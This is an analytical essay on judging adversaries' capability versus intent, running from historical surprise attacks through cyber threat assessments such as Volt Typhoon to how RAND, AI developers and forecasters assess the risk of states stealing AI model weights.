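Such errors can feed the cycle of arming and fear that Singer wanted to break. According to the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a study guide to strategic theory, a state may see its rival's weapons purchases as proof of aggression without applying the same reasoning to its own. Jervis called this the spiral model and associated it with 1914. He contrasted it with the model of 1939, in which an aggressor underestimates other states' willingness to fight. Threats make matters worse in the first situation but may prevent war in the second, so officials who misjudge intent can choose a policy that backfires.

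Jervis, whom the wiki quotes, advised people debating policy to ask what behaviour by the adversary would count as evidence for each view. The US estimates of Gorbachev would have done badly on this test, because analysts treated his arms control offers as propaganda in a campaign of deception and would presumably have treated a refusal to negotiate as hostility. Cyrus Vance, Carter's secretary of state, had the opposite problem. He thought the Soviet Union was merely opportunistic, and when it invaded Afghanistan, he called the invasion an aberration and kept his view. He may have been right about Soviet aims, but it is hard to say what would have changed his mind.

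### Three invasions

The best-known failures to recognise intent come from wars, which makes them a biased sample. adambrown.info's *jervis war and misperception*, notes on a later Jervis article, records his complaint that scholars study wars more than peace and so know little about how accurate perceptions are in peacetime. Cases that ended in an attack include no false alarms, so they can show how analysts come to discount a real intent, but not whether this happens more often than false alarms.

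Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973. Israeli military intelligence had watched both armies build up, but its chief, Eli Zeira, still rated war unlikely the day before. This judgment rested on an assumption Israelis later called "the conception", that Egypt would not fight until it had the long-range aircraft or missiles to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. The assumption had some basis in earlier Egyptian thinking. But President Anwar Sadat had since decided to fight with the weapons he had, aiming to cross the Suez Canal and force a diplomatic settlement, which did not require the capability to defeat Israel. The analysts had judged Egypt's capability against the wrong aim and concluded that it did not intend to attack.

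The build-up was also weaker evidence than it looks now. Egypt had exercised near the canal before, and in the spring of 1973 Israel had raised its readiness for a war that did not come. Zeira had doubted that alarm too, and had been right. *Sudden Attack*, a discussion of the intelligence scholar Uri Bar-Joseph's work from the Israeli think tank INSS, reports another explanation. Bar-Joseph argues that Zeira misled political leaders by not telling them that special means of collecting intelligence had not been switched on. If so, better reasoning about intent might not have been enough.

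Critics saw a similar conception behind Israel's surprise in October 2023, the belief that Hamas was deterred and busy governing Gaza. The Combating Terrorism Center lists this among many proposed causes, along with a failure to appreciate Hamas's capabilities, so the case does not clearly separate misjudged intent from misjudged capability.

By the end of July 1990 Iraq had roughly 100,000 troops near Kuwait. US agencies could see them, but many officials thought Saddam Hussein was bluffing to get money and concessions over oil. This was reasonable because Iraq had large debts and real complaints about Kuwaiti oil production, Saddam had told the US ambassador that he would hold off while talks offered hope, and Arab leaders were reassuring Washington. On 25 July Charles Allen, the US intelligence community's senior warning officer, put the chance of some military operation at about 60 percent.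 Iraq invaded on 2 August.

Troops on a border could mean a bluff or an invasion. More useful evidence was anything an invasion needed and a bluff did not, such as enough fuel, ammunition and artillery to keep an advance going. Even that could mislead, since a good bluffer might move those supplies too to look convincing. Iraq moved elite divisions towards Kuwait again in October 1994, the United States rushed forces to the region, and the Iraqis withdrew. Perhaps the American response stopped an invasion, or perhaps Iraq was never going to invade. We cannot tell which from the success of the 1990 warning.

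From late 2021, US agencies correctly warned that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine, but they were much less accurate about what would follow the 2022 invasion. American officials thought Kyiv might fall within days, and it held. Scott Berrier, who led the Defense Intelligence Agency, later told Congress that he had wrongly questioned the Ukrainians' will to fight. Analysts therefore overestimated Russia's performance partly because they underestimated Ukraine's and misjudged Ukrainian intent.

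French intelligence made nearly the reverse mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, then head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that his services had thought conquering Ukraine would be monstrously costly and that Russia had other options. They judged the difficulty of the war better than the Americans did but were wrong about Russia's decision. Engelsberg Ideas' *The misfortunes of war* gives the likely reason, which is that the Russians had grossly underestimated Ukraine's capacity and will and assumed they could subjugate the country in ten days. To forecast the invasion, the French needed to know how difficult President Putin thought it would be.

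The American success shows that a government can sometimes judge intent better than capability, contrary to the usual rule, though one case doesn't establish that this is common. Russia had to assemble an enormous force in view of satellites, and US agencies appear to have had unusually good information about its plans. An analyst looking for a smaller and quieter operation would probably have neither advantage.

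## Capability and intent in cyber threat assessments

A hacking operation may need only a few dozen people and software that no outsider has seen, so analysts have much less evidence to go on than when an army masses on a border. Herbert Lin, who had directed the US National Research Council's 2009 study of American cyberattack policy, argued in *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012) that this shortage of evidence pushes estimates of both capability and intent towards the worst case, though for different reasons.

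### How evenly matched sides come to look uneven

An analyst who has never seen a foreign army's new tank can still be sure that it does not cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour, because no plausible tank does. Analysts can't use experience to set such limits on software, so someone has to obtain a hacking tool and take its code apart to find out what it can do. Lin gives the example of Slammer, a self-spreading program that infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers within ten minutes in January 2003. It would have done far more damage if its author had not made a mistake in the code that picked random targets, and only people who read the code could have known that.

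A tool's effect also depends on the target. Engineers can calculate what a bomb will do to a bunker and test the answer on a replica. They have no comparable method for software, because a small difference in how the victim has set up its network may change the result completely.

Counting an adversary's tools or hackers does little to measure its capability. Software is easy to copy, so a thousand copies of a tool are no stronger than one, and a tool built for a single target adds nothing against any other. A few excellent hackers probably matter more than many average ones, and it is unclear whom to count. Lin mentions reports of "patriotic hackers" in China who may act in the country's interest without much coordination with its government. Capability is also hard to observe, because states can rehearse on their own networks, out of foreigners' sight. A victim that noticed the method used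 in a past operation has probably fixed the vulnerability, so the adversary would use a different method in a real conflict.

Some commentators have inferred a state's cyber capability from its activity. After Russia hacked the US Democratic National Committee, they wrote that Russia's cyber capabilities were growing impressively. Craig and Valeriano, in *How to Think About a State's Cyber Capabilities*, object that a state that hacks more often is not necessarily better at it. A more capable state may hold back its best tools, since the victim learns something from each use.

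Analysts then have to fill the gap. Many feel obliged to describe the worst that could happen, and policymakers have little patience with an assessment full of doubts. In Lin's account, the analyst therefore assumes that the adversary has every tool it could possibly have, that each tool works as well as it could, and that its operators make no mistakes. The analyst knows more about the home side's defences and expects them to perform as they do on average. If the two sides are equal, this method will always put the adversary ahead.

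Suppose attackers and defenders both score between 40 and 80 on the same scale, with an average of 60. The analyst compares the adversary's best score, 80, with the home side's average, 60, and reports a gap of 20 points. An analyst in the other country who uses the same method will also find their side 20 points behind. Both governments then have a reason to build more, which is the cycle Singer wanted to break.

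President Lyndon Johnson said in 1967 that satellite photographs had shown American guesses about enemy missiles to be "way off", and that the United States had been building things it did not need. Analysts cannot check estimates of an adversary's cyber capability this way, because satellites cannot photograph malware.

Lin reasons from how analysts work and did not compare cyber assessments with the capabilities adversaries turned out to have, so his article does not show how large the bias is. Analysts may also know their own side less well than he supposes. Large organisations often cannot list every machine on their networks, and an intruder looks for the weakest one, so an estimate based on average defences may overstate how secure the defender is. The true gap between the two sides could then be as wide as the worst-case estimate, though for a reason the analyst did not consider.

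### Why estimates of intent drift towards the worst case

Analysts usually have even less evidence about intent than about capability, so they reason from general principles. The United States depends heavily on computers, and its rivals cannot match its conventional forces, so they have good reason to look for weaknesses elsewhere. Lin describes analysts who conclude from this that adversaries will target American computers whenever they can. The premises are reasonable, but they show only that adversaries have an interest in such attacks. Analysts then look for confirmation in the adversary's military doctrine, which they read as a statement of intent, and dismiss more reassuring writings as propaganda.

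Lin expects assessments of intent to become steadily more dire unless something counteracts this, because nobody can refute the worst case without hard evidence. He quotes a former Justice Department official who described colleagues as "often wrong, but never in doubt". They had been confident about the source, intent and scope of an attack and were wrong about all three.

Lin thought the cyber threat to the United States was serious and growing, and he accepted that someone with complete information might find its adversaries' intentions as bad as those in the worst-case assessment. The method for estimating capability is biased, because it produces a gap even when the two sides are equal, but the estimate of intent only lacks evidence and could still be right. A reader who instead assumes that the adversary is harmless has no better evidence than the analyst had.

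### What an intrusion reveals about its purpose

Intrusions are the one kind of evidence analysts have in quantity, but the same intrusion can serve several purposes. Suppose someone breaks into an electricity company, collects passwords and copies a diagram of the network. A spy would do this to reach the managers' email or the company's designs, a military hacker to learn which machines could cut off the power, and a criminal to sell the access or lock the company's files for ransom. In the first weeks, the three intrusions may look nearly identical. They are more likely to differ later, in what the intruders copy, how long they stay without taking anything, and whether they look for the machines that control physical equipment.

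It is often also unclear who the intruder was. Lin imagines that investigators trace an operation to computers in a country called Zendia. The Zendian leadership may have ordered it. Junior officials may have acted without telling the leadership, or private citizens may have acted while the government looked away. The government may have hired a criminal gang. Or foreigners may have taken over the computers without Zendia's involvement. The technical traces could be the same in all five cases, but the cases imply very different things about Zendia's intent.

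Attribution has since improved. In 2014 US prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers by name with hacking American companies. But identifying an officer's unit does not always reveal what the unit wanted, because a military unit may both spy and prepare for war.

Careless vocabulary makes it easier to confuse capability with intent. Lin keeps the word "cyber-attack" for disruptive operations and calls espionage "cyber-exploitation". Most states spy on each other without going to war over it. In 2008, Congressman Frank Wolf used the word "attack" when he described how someone in China had got into four of his office's computers, which held his casework on dissidents. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the same word in 2007 after an intruder apparently stole data from a list of its visitors. Neither account described any damage to a system. The word "attack" implies an intent to disrupt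 that the evidence did not show, and someone who hears that China has attacked Congress may reasonably think of retaliation.

### The argument that cyber warnings are inflated

In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?*, Brito and Watkins (2012) asked why the public should believe warnings about cyber threats. They compared these warnings with official claims about Iraq before the 2003 invasion and with the "bomber gap" of the 1950s, when Americans wrongly feared that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in long-range bombers. They argued that officials had published very little evidence that anyone could check, while a growing industry stood to profit from alarm. They asked the government to declassify some evidence and to stop treating crime, spying and war as a single danger.

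The last request is the most useful for judging intent, since a count of all hostile activity is little help in estimating how much of it is intended as preparation for war. The two historical parallels are less helpful because the bomber gap was an error about capability, and Iraq was largely one too, although American officials also made claims about what Saddam Hussein would do with his supposed weapons.

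Princeton CITP's blog reply, *Don't love the cyber bomb, but don't ignore it either*, rejected Brito and Watkins's conclusions. Perhaps the best answer to them is that public evidence would be scarce even if the threat were real, because agencies that can see an adversary's operations seldom want to reveal how. A warning can also be true even if it comes from someone who sells protection, just as burglary is real although locksmiths profit from it. Brito and Watkins did establish that outsiders had poor grounds for confidence, which is a good reason to ask for evidence but not to think the threat small.

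Political scientist Erik Gartzke's *The Myth of Cyberwar* (2013) criticizes forecasters of cyberwar for arguing "from opportunity to outcome". Pedestrians walk in front of stopped cars even though any driver could kill them by touching the accelerator, and the United States could probably conquer Canada but does not. People and states can so often do harm, and so rarely do it, that ability alone predicts very little, so a forecaster also has to explain what the attacker would gain.

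Gartzke thinks the gain from cyberwar is usually small, partly because the damage is temporary. He imagines the Japanese attacking Pearl Harbor with bombs that disable ships for only a few days or weeks. Japan would have enraged the United States without weakening it for long, so the raid would have been worthwhile only as the start of an invasion. Threats of cyberattack also work badly, because a state that wants concessions must prove that it can, for example, switch off its victim's electricity, and doing so reveals a vulnerability that the victim can then fix. If the threat is anonymous, the victim does not know whom to give in to. He therefore expects cyberattacks to accompany conventional force, and thinks that countries safe from invasion have little to fear from them.

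Lucas Kello took a different view in an article in the same issue of *International Security* as Gartzke's. *Correspondence: a cyber disagreement* quotes him as saying that thinking in terms of war misses the essence of the danger, because hacking widens the range of possible harms between war and peace. This is a fair point, though Gartzke could answer that such harms also need a motive.

A stronger objection starts from Gartzke's own premise that temporary damage can bring a tactical advantage when an attacker follows it up with force. China could benefit from a few days of disruption in the United States without invading it. If the two countries were fighting over Taiwan, a delay in moving American forces across the Pacific might matter a great deal, and Chinese forces would be in place to exploit it. Gartzke measures the danger to the United States mainly by whether an enemy could subdue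 it, which is much too strict a test for a war on the other side of an ocean.

His argument also does not apply to theft. A thief can keep using a stolen secret without sending in troops, and usually prefers to remain anonymous. An adversary with no motive for cyberwar may still have one for stealing an AI model's weights.

Lindsay (2015), in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity*, was similarly sceptical about the threat from China. He judged that Western states outmatched China's cyber capabilities, and that China gained too much from an open internet to try seriously to undermine it. China's military doctrine was aggressive, but he thought China lacked the capacity to carry it out, so inferring its capability from its doctrine would lead to an overestimate. He also expected a version of the stability-instability paradox, an idea from nuclear strategy. When both sides fear a major war,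 each may feel freer to provoke the other in small ways, so minor incidents multiply while severe ones remain rare. In *Exaggerating the Chinese Cyber Threat*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, he warned that misjudging the threat could lead to miscalculation in a crisis.

The judgment about capability now looks outdated. *The Cyber Gap* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, describes a Chinese hacking apparatus that rivals the American one in sophistication and scale. Lindsay's point about China's stake in the internet is also limited, because a state can want the internet to work in peacetime and still want to switch off particular power stations during a war. His forecast about severity has been more accurate. China has spied on a huge scale, but nobody has publicly tied it to a destructive attack on American infrastructure.

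### Two assessments that kept the factors apart

American intelligence officials have not always drifted the way Lin feared. Sean Kanuck, then the national intelligence officer for cyber issues, told a conference that the most damaging attacks were among the least likely. According to AFCEA's *The Most Capable Cyber Attackers Are Less Likely to Attack*, he reasoned that only powerful states could carry out such attacks, and that those states knew doing so would be against their interests. He expected them to keep spying, but to try to cripple the United States only in a major war or perhaps in a conflict that threatened their regimes. Less capable states such as Iran might be more willing to attack. Criminals would also hold back, because they made their money from the systems that such attacks would destroy.

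Kanuck thus saw less intent in the more capable adversaries. An analyst who ranked the same states by capability alone would put Russia and China at the top for every kind of attack, including the kind they had least reason to launch in peacetime.

The 2013 Worldwide Threat Assessment, which Director of National Intelligence James Clapper presented to Congress, has the same structure. The intelligence agencies saw a "remote chance" that a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure would cause lasting, widespread disruption, such as a regional power cut, within two years. They judged that most adversaries lacked the skill for such an attack, and that Russia and China, though more advanced, were unlikely to launch one outside a military conflict or a crisis that they believed threatened their vital interests. Less skilled but more motivated adversaries might get into some badly protected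 networks, but would probably struggle to cause widespread harm. The agencies also defined cyberattack and cyber espionage separately, much as Lin had recommended a year earlier.

The separate reasons for each group let a reader work out that a crisis should change the forecast for Russia and China, and that an improvement in their skills should change it for the other groups.

Later events fit this forecast fairly well. In 2014 hackers wiped computers at the Las Vegas Sands casino company and at Sony Pictures, and US officials blamed Iran for the first attack and North Korea for the second. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. Russia, already in conflict with Ukraine, is usually blamed. These are only a few cases, and a forecast that something has only a remote chance of happening is easy to get right. Still, the weaker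 and angrier states did the damage in the United States, as Kanuck had expected.

### Volt Typhoon, where the choice of targets was the evidence

In May 2023 Microsoft reported that a Chinese state-backed group it called Volt Typhoon had broken into infrastructure organisations in Guam and elsewhere in the United States. Guam has large American bases that would matter in a war over Taiwan. Microsoft had moderate confidence that the group was developing the ability to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis. In February 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI said with high confidence that the group was pre-positioning itself, or getting into networks in advance so it could disrupt physical operations later.

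The agencies inferred this mainly from the group's choice of targets. Its victims included communications, energy, transport and water organisations, some of which held little information of value to a foreign intelligence service. In some networks the group had kept access for at least five years. It collected information about the systems that run physical equipment, and in one case it obtained login details that could have given it access to water treatment plants and an electrical substation. The agencies concluded that the targets and behaviour did not fit ordinary espionage.

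If the group were only spying, it would probably concentrate on organisations with valuable information and take that information out. A water utility is a much more likely target for a group that wants to be able to cut off the water. The group's stealth is much weaker evidence of its intent, because both kinds of intruder want to stay hidden.

The agencies' conclusion is probably right, although other explanations remain possible. Hackers sometimes use small, badly defended networks as relays to reach others, and Volt Typhoon certainly used hijacked home and office routers this way. A unit may also collect whatever access it finds, because it might be useful one day or because superiors judge the unit by its number of break-ins. But neither explanation accounts very well for years of interest in control systems.

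The intrusions showed an intent to be able to disrupt, which is narrower than an intent to disrupt. Somebody in China apparently ordered the preparation, but a list of victims is not evidence of whether anyone has decided to use it, or in what circumstances. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed potentially crippling malware in Russia's electricity grid, partly as a warning and partly to be ready if a major conflict broke out. Few Americans would have taken this as proof that their government had decided to use the malware.

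Ferren and colleagues think that China wants leverage in peacetime and the means to cause havoc in a war. Leverage is harder to establish because, on Gartzke's reasoning, a victim that learns of the access will remove it. But removing it has proved difficult. The FBI broke up Volt Typhoon's network of hijacked routers around the end of 2023, and *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that researchers have since traced a second network through three years of operations. According to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026), the second network runs on a rapidly changing series of compromised devices, and the group has used it to get into hundreds of critical infrastructure networks. Access that survives exposure could be of some use as a threat.

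The new findings complicate the original inference slightly, because DiMolfetta lists government and defence networks among the targets, and those have obvious value to a spy. The inference still holds for a water company, which has little to steal, but not for a defence network, where the group may have been spying, preparing for war or both.

China's foreign ministry dismissed the 2023 findings as disinformation by the United States and its allies, and in 2024 a Chinese government cybersecurity centre claimed that Volt Typhoon was a criminal ransomware group. These denials are poor evidence either way, since a government would issue them whether or not it was responsible. But a ransomware group should demand money, and the agencies described no such demands. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2025 that at a private meeting in Geneva in December 2024, a Chinese official made indirect,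 ambiguous remarks that most of the American delegation took as an admission and as a warning about US support for Taiwan. If the delegation understood them correctly, these remarks are better evidence of intent than anything in the networks.

### The wording of the 2026 assessment

In their March 2025 annual assessment, the US intelligence agencies were fairly explicit about what China was preparing for. MeriTalk quotes the assessment as describing Volt Typhoon as a campaign to gain access to infrastructure "for attacks during crisis or conflict", which covers both the purpose of the access and the circumstances for using it.

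The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment is vaguer. The agencies again called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, private and infrastructure networks. On capability, they wrote that China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and ransomware groups "have the ability to pre-position or execute disruptive and destructive attacks". They thought these adversaries would almost certainly continue their malicious activity to gain intelligence and money. They also wrote that China and Russia were continuing research and pre-positioning to advance their cyberattack capabilities "for use against the U.S."

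The agencies distinguish intent from capability much more clearly for Iran. They wrote that Iran "maintains persistent intent" to target the United States and its allies, but that it had struggled to defend itself or hit back in its twelve-day war with Israel in 2025. Together, these statements show that Iran's intent exceeds its capability. The corresponding passage on China does not use the word "intent".

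Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, named the purposes more carefully when she presented the assessment to the Senate. In her opening statement (2026), she said the adversaries seek access to collect intelligence, "create options for future disruption" and make money. The word "options" fits the Volt Typhoon evidence, because someone who creates an option has not yet decided to use it. But she applied the whole list to four states and the ransomware groups together, so listeners could not tell which actor had which purpose.

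Montgomery and Yang (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, praised parts of the cyber analysis in *What the 2026 Intelligence Assessment Gets Right—and Wrong*. But they argued that the agencies had understated the risk and hedged on specific operations already under way. Emilio Iasiello, a longtime cyber intelligence analyst, defended the assessment in OODA Loop's *Why Restraint Defines the 2026 Threat Assessment*. He noted that the critics wanted the agencies to name Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon, a second Chinese group, which broke into American telecommunications companies. He argued that a public document should show how the government ranks its worries, that utilities can get the details they need in private briefings, and that saying more might reveal how the agencies get their information. He also thought that analysts should resist filling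 gaps in their knowledge with speculation, a habit Lin had warned about.

Iasiello's defence explains the missing names better than the missing condition. The agencies had already published that condition, "during crisis or conflict", in 2025, so dropping it protected no secret. Without it, the 2026 text gives less evidence than the 2025 text and, if anything, makes a stronger claim about intent, because "for use against the U.S." does not say when. Montgomery and Yang are right that the public version gives too little detail about what China has done, but it is less clear that it understates what China intends to do.

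The second Volt Typhoon network was already operating when the assessment appeared, though researchers did not make it public until seven months later. Its existence strengthens the critics' case that the agencies should have said more about current operations. It is much weaker evidence about whether Beijing would order an attack outside a war. The agencies thought such an attack unlikely in 2013 and did not address the question in the 2026 cyber passage.

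## What attacker scales and public warnings say about the theft of model weights

American agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose from years of intrusions. People who warn that foreign spies will steal AI model weights can show the public much less evidence of that kind, so they usually start from what attackers can do. Many of them, and some AI companies, rely on *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the American research non-profit RAND (2024) that tried to work out how much security a company would need against different kinds of attacker.

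### RAND's scale of attackers

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. With their advice it defined five levels of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, which rank attacks by the money, time, people and infrastructure behind them. An attacker at one level can also do everything that attackers at the lower levels can. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a set of predictions about AI security, restates the definitions, which are roughly these:

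| Level | Typical attack | Budget up to | Time | People and resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks | $1,000 | Days | No existing infrastructure |
| OC2 | Professional hackers on low-priority attacks | $10,000 | Weeks | Their own infrastructure, no access inside the target |
| OC3 | Leading criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | $1 million | Months | About 10 professionals, with major infrastructure or an insider |
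| OC4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence services | $10 million | A year | About 100 people and state resources |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | $1 billion | Several years | About 1,000 people and infrastructure built over decades |

The levels describe operations, and one state can run operations at several levels. Leading services and state-sponsored groups carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year worldwide. OC5 operations are the few that a state makes a top priority, and RAND notes that even the most advanced states rarely mount them. The two levels differ largely in how much priority a state chooses to give the operation. China could probably mount an OC5 operation, and in that sense it is "an OC5 actor". Predicting that an AI company will face such an operation also requires assuming that China's leaders will choose to make it a top priority.

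This can change an estimate a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company would stop 90 percent of OC4 operations but only 30 percent of OC5 operations. Suppose also that a state has a 0.5 chance of sending an OC4 operation against it this year, and a 0.05 chance of sending an OC5 operation instead. The chance of a theft is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.7, or about 0.09, and more than half of that comes from OC4 operations. An analyst who assumed an OC5 attack was certain would estimate 0.7.

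RAND also listed 38 methods that could help a thief reach a model's weights, and had the experts score each method's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) at each attacker level. A score roughly represents the chance that a single operation at that level would succeed with that method. Success requires that the target have the relevant weakness, that the attacker be able to exploit it, and that the attacker be willing to do so, given the costs and risks, "when necessary to steal model weights".

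The scores take into account an attacker's willingness to use a particular method. A method should get a lower score if a service would never try it because exposure would cause a scandal. But a service's lack of interest in the model doesn't change the score, because RAND told the experts to assume that the attacker wanted the weights.

A score of 5 also does not mean that a theft from a leading AI company is likely. The experts imagined an average technology company with only basic security, and they scored the most capable attacker at each level. They counted a method as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker still needed other methods to steal them. But each score is for one operation, and RAND points out that the chance of at least one success rises if many attackers try.

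The experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers, OC1 to OC3, than about OC4 and OC5, the levels that warnings about China concern. RAND reported a "center of mass" of opinion for each score, but overruled experts who thought a method infeasible when there were documented cases of its use.

RAND thought its assessment was more likely to understate the danger than to exaggerate it. National security experts told its researchers that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. If they are right, the absence of known break-ins is only weak evidence that a company is secure, though the secrecy of other operations is no evidence that anyone has broken into it. RAND also observed that states reuse their tools and infrastructure, so another operation costs them much less than the first. This affects intent as well as capability, because a state needs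 less reason to attempt a cheaper operation.

By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of a leading model leaked permanently onto the public internet. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral, and people with legitimate access seem to have passed on the files. These leaks show how much opportunity can matter, but they are not evidence of what any intelligence service wants.

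### Algorithmic secrets and an explicit "if"

RAND's second study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), applies the same five levels to the unpublished methods behind AI models. It is more explicit than the first study that its findings are conditional. The researchers asked what security an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given insight against an adversary with a given level of capability. Whether that protection is worth its cost depends partly on who the adversaries are, and the researchers call such questions "judgments that we do not attempt to make".

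The RAND report gives the example of a company that protects its weights at level 4 but its insights at only level 2, because it thinks adversaries are more likely to go after the weights. The company's view of intent affects its choice of defence, but that view is clearly not a RAND finding.

The experts in this study thought that attackers at every level, including amateurs, could quite feasibly obtain insights by recruiting people or exploiting their careless habits. Employees also give secrets away by accident, in conversations and conference talks. Capability therefore does little to narrow the list of people who might steal a secret, and an analyst forecasting who will take it has to rely on evidence of who wants it. Capability narrows the list more for weights, because the files are so large. Dean compares 2 terabytes for a model's weights with 1 kilobyte for an important secret, which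 he calls a difference of about a million times, though it is two billion.

A state that wants American AI technology, but not badly enough for a top-priority operation, might therefore go after the methods first. They can be very valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a thief who obtained a year's improvements could cut the computing power needed by almost two-thirds.

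### The attackers that developers plan for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, considers different attackers depending on what a model can do. If a model could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic is concerned about individuals and small teams, and recommends precautions against opportunistic theft. If a model could do the work of top research teams, Anthropic thinks the developer should show that stealing the weights would not make any team, "including those backed by top-tier states", significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The recommendations do not name a country.

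Anthropic offers these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to follow them on its own. For the weapons risks, it plans to maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. When Anthropic introduced them in May 2025, it described the security measures as protecting weights against non-state attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company. According to its version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company also narrowed the standard that month to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. Previously, it had explicitly excluded only state-compromised insiders who were highly sophisticated.

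Anthropic excluded the state programmes because it expected testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm those states could already do. That reason concerns consequences, though readers could easily mistake the exclusions for a judgment that states were not interested. A state might still want the model for commercial reasons, or to help its own developers catch up.

For models that could automate research, Anthropic recommends security roughly equal to RAND's Security Level 4, which should withstand OC4 attacks. But the attackers Anthropic names include top-tier states, which can mount stronger, OC5 attacks. Anthropic may think a top-priority operation is unlikely, or Level 5 impractical, but it gives no reason alongside the recommendation. It also says that developers under a credible safety regime would not have to treat one another as threats to their weights. This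 exempts some capable actors because of the rules they have accepted, which is closer to judging intent than anything in RAND's scale.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses RAND's levels. For models that could help with biological and similar weapons, Google recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from such a model have low to medium resources, so they are unlikely to have an OC3 group's ability to steal it. This approach sensibly considers capability and intent together.

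Google recommends the same level for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, even though it says these "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors". It thinks society could adapt after a theft and stronger security would hold back innovation too much. Google recommends Level 4 only for a model that could fully automate the work of its AI research teams, and it stresses that the whole field would have to do the same. The recommended security level therefore does not show whether Google expects a state to attack or has seen signs of a plan.

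### Aschenbrenner's forecast of leaks

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, published a long essay about artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. He thought American companies might build it by about 2027, and that China could take it from them. His case includes claims of several kinds:

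| Claim | What it is about |
|---|---|
| Even after a crash security programme by the companies, China could probably take the weights if this was its top priority | Capability, on a condition |
| Thousands of people have access to the companies' main secrets, with almost no background checks | Opportunity |
| China's leaders are probably not yet convinced of AGI's importance | Present intent |
| AI will become the top priority of every intelligence agency | Future intent |
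| The companies will leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months | Forecast of an outcome |

The claim in the first row came from an unnamed security expert, and Aschenbrenner included the expert's condition, "if it was their #1 priority". He also wrote that the Chinese leadership "probably isn't fully AGI-pilled yet", and so was not yet making its most extreme efforts. He thought American companies had some time, provided their security improved faster than Chinese espionage intensified. Quoting only the expert's estimate omits both the condition and Aschenbrenner's qualifications.

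Aschenbrenner's reason for expecting China's intent to grow is separate from the skill of its hackers. He thinks AI's military importance will become obvious as AGI approaches, and that states will then accept costs and risks they would refuse today. He did not think China had much reason to steal OpenAI's GPT-4, because the weights would be of little use without the methods behind them. His argument therefore implies changes that analysts could look for in what Chinese leaders believe and how much effort their intelligence services make. He still assumes that a state that sees the value of AGI will choose to steal it, but whether China would do so also depends on its alternatives.

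The forecast in the last row is consistent with Aschenbrenner's view that Chinese leaders were not yet very interested, because it concerns algorithmic secrets. He thought companies guarded these so badly that a spy could pick them up at San Francisco parties, so even modest intent could produce a leak through ordinary industrial espionage. The same argument does not support a forecast that China would steal a model's weights by that date, because stealing weights would be much harder.

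The 24 months ended in June 2026, and public evidence does not settle whether he was right. American prosecutors had accused a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms, but those thefts took place in 2022 and 2023, before the forecast. A Chinese hacking group sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees, which shows that it tried to gain access but not what it was after.

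In July 2026 former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American AI companies needed better protection from spies. Defense One's account, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026), mentions past thefts of data on military aircraft and accusations that Chinese firms had distilled American models, but no confirmed theft of weights or of a key breakthrough. A confirmed case may exist elsewhere, and the leak of an idea might never be discovered. If a Chinese developer uses a method that an American company kept secret, it may have stolen the method, hired someone who knew it, or worked it out independently. Aschenbrenner did not say what evidence would distinguish these explanations, so both he and his critics can claim that events have supported them.

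### AI 2027 and the poll of security professionals

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly powerful AI. In mid-2026 China's leader, previously suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI, and the intelligence agencies step up plans to steal OpenBrain's weights. They believe they can do it, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. Chinese leaders wonder whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. In February 2027 they decide the newest model is important enough and order the theft.

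In this story, China's intent to steal the model develops from an interest into a decision and then an order. China wants the model because it has far less computing power than the United States and the model would speed up its research. Russia also has the intent but lacks the capability. It fails to get the model because it has not put spies in the right places.

The Chinese leaders' dilemma is also useful in real assessments. A state that expects only one chance to steal a model may wait for a more valuable one. Several years with no sign of theft would then be weak evidence that the state did not intend to steal, though they would fit a state with no such intent at least as well.

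AI 2027 is a fictional scenario, presented as one of many possible futures. Its authors chose 2027 because they thought it the most likely single year for AGI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Heuer's warning that detail makes a scenario seem more probable applies strongly here, since the theft depends on a particular country, company, model and month. The chosen date had not arrived by December 2026, so nobody could yet say whether it was right.

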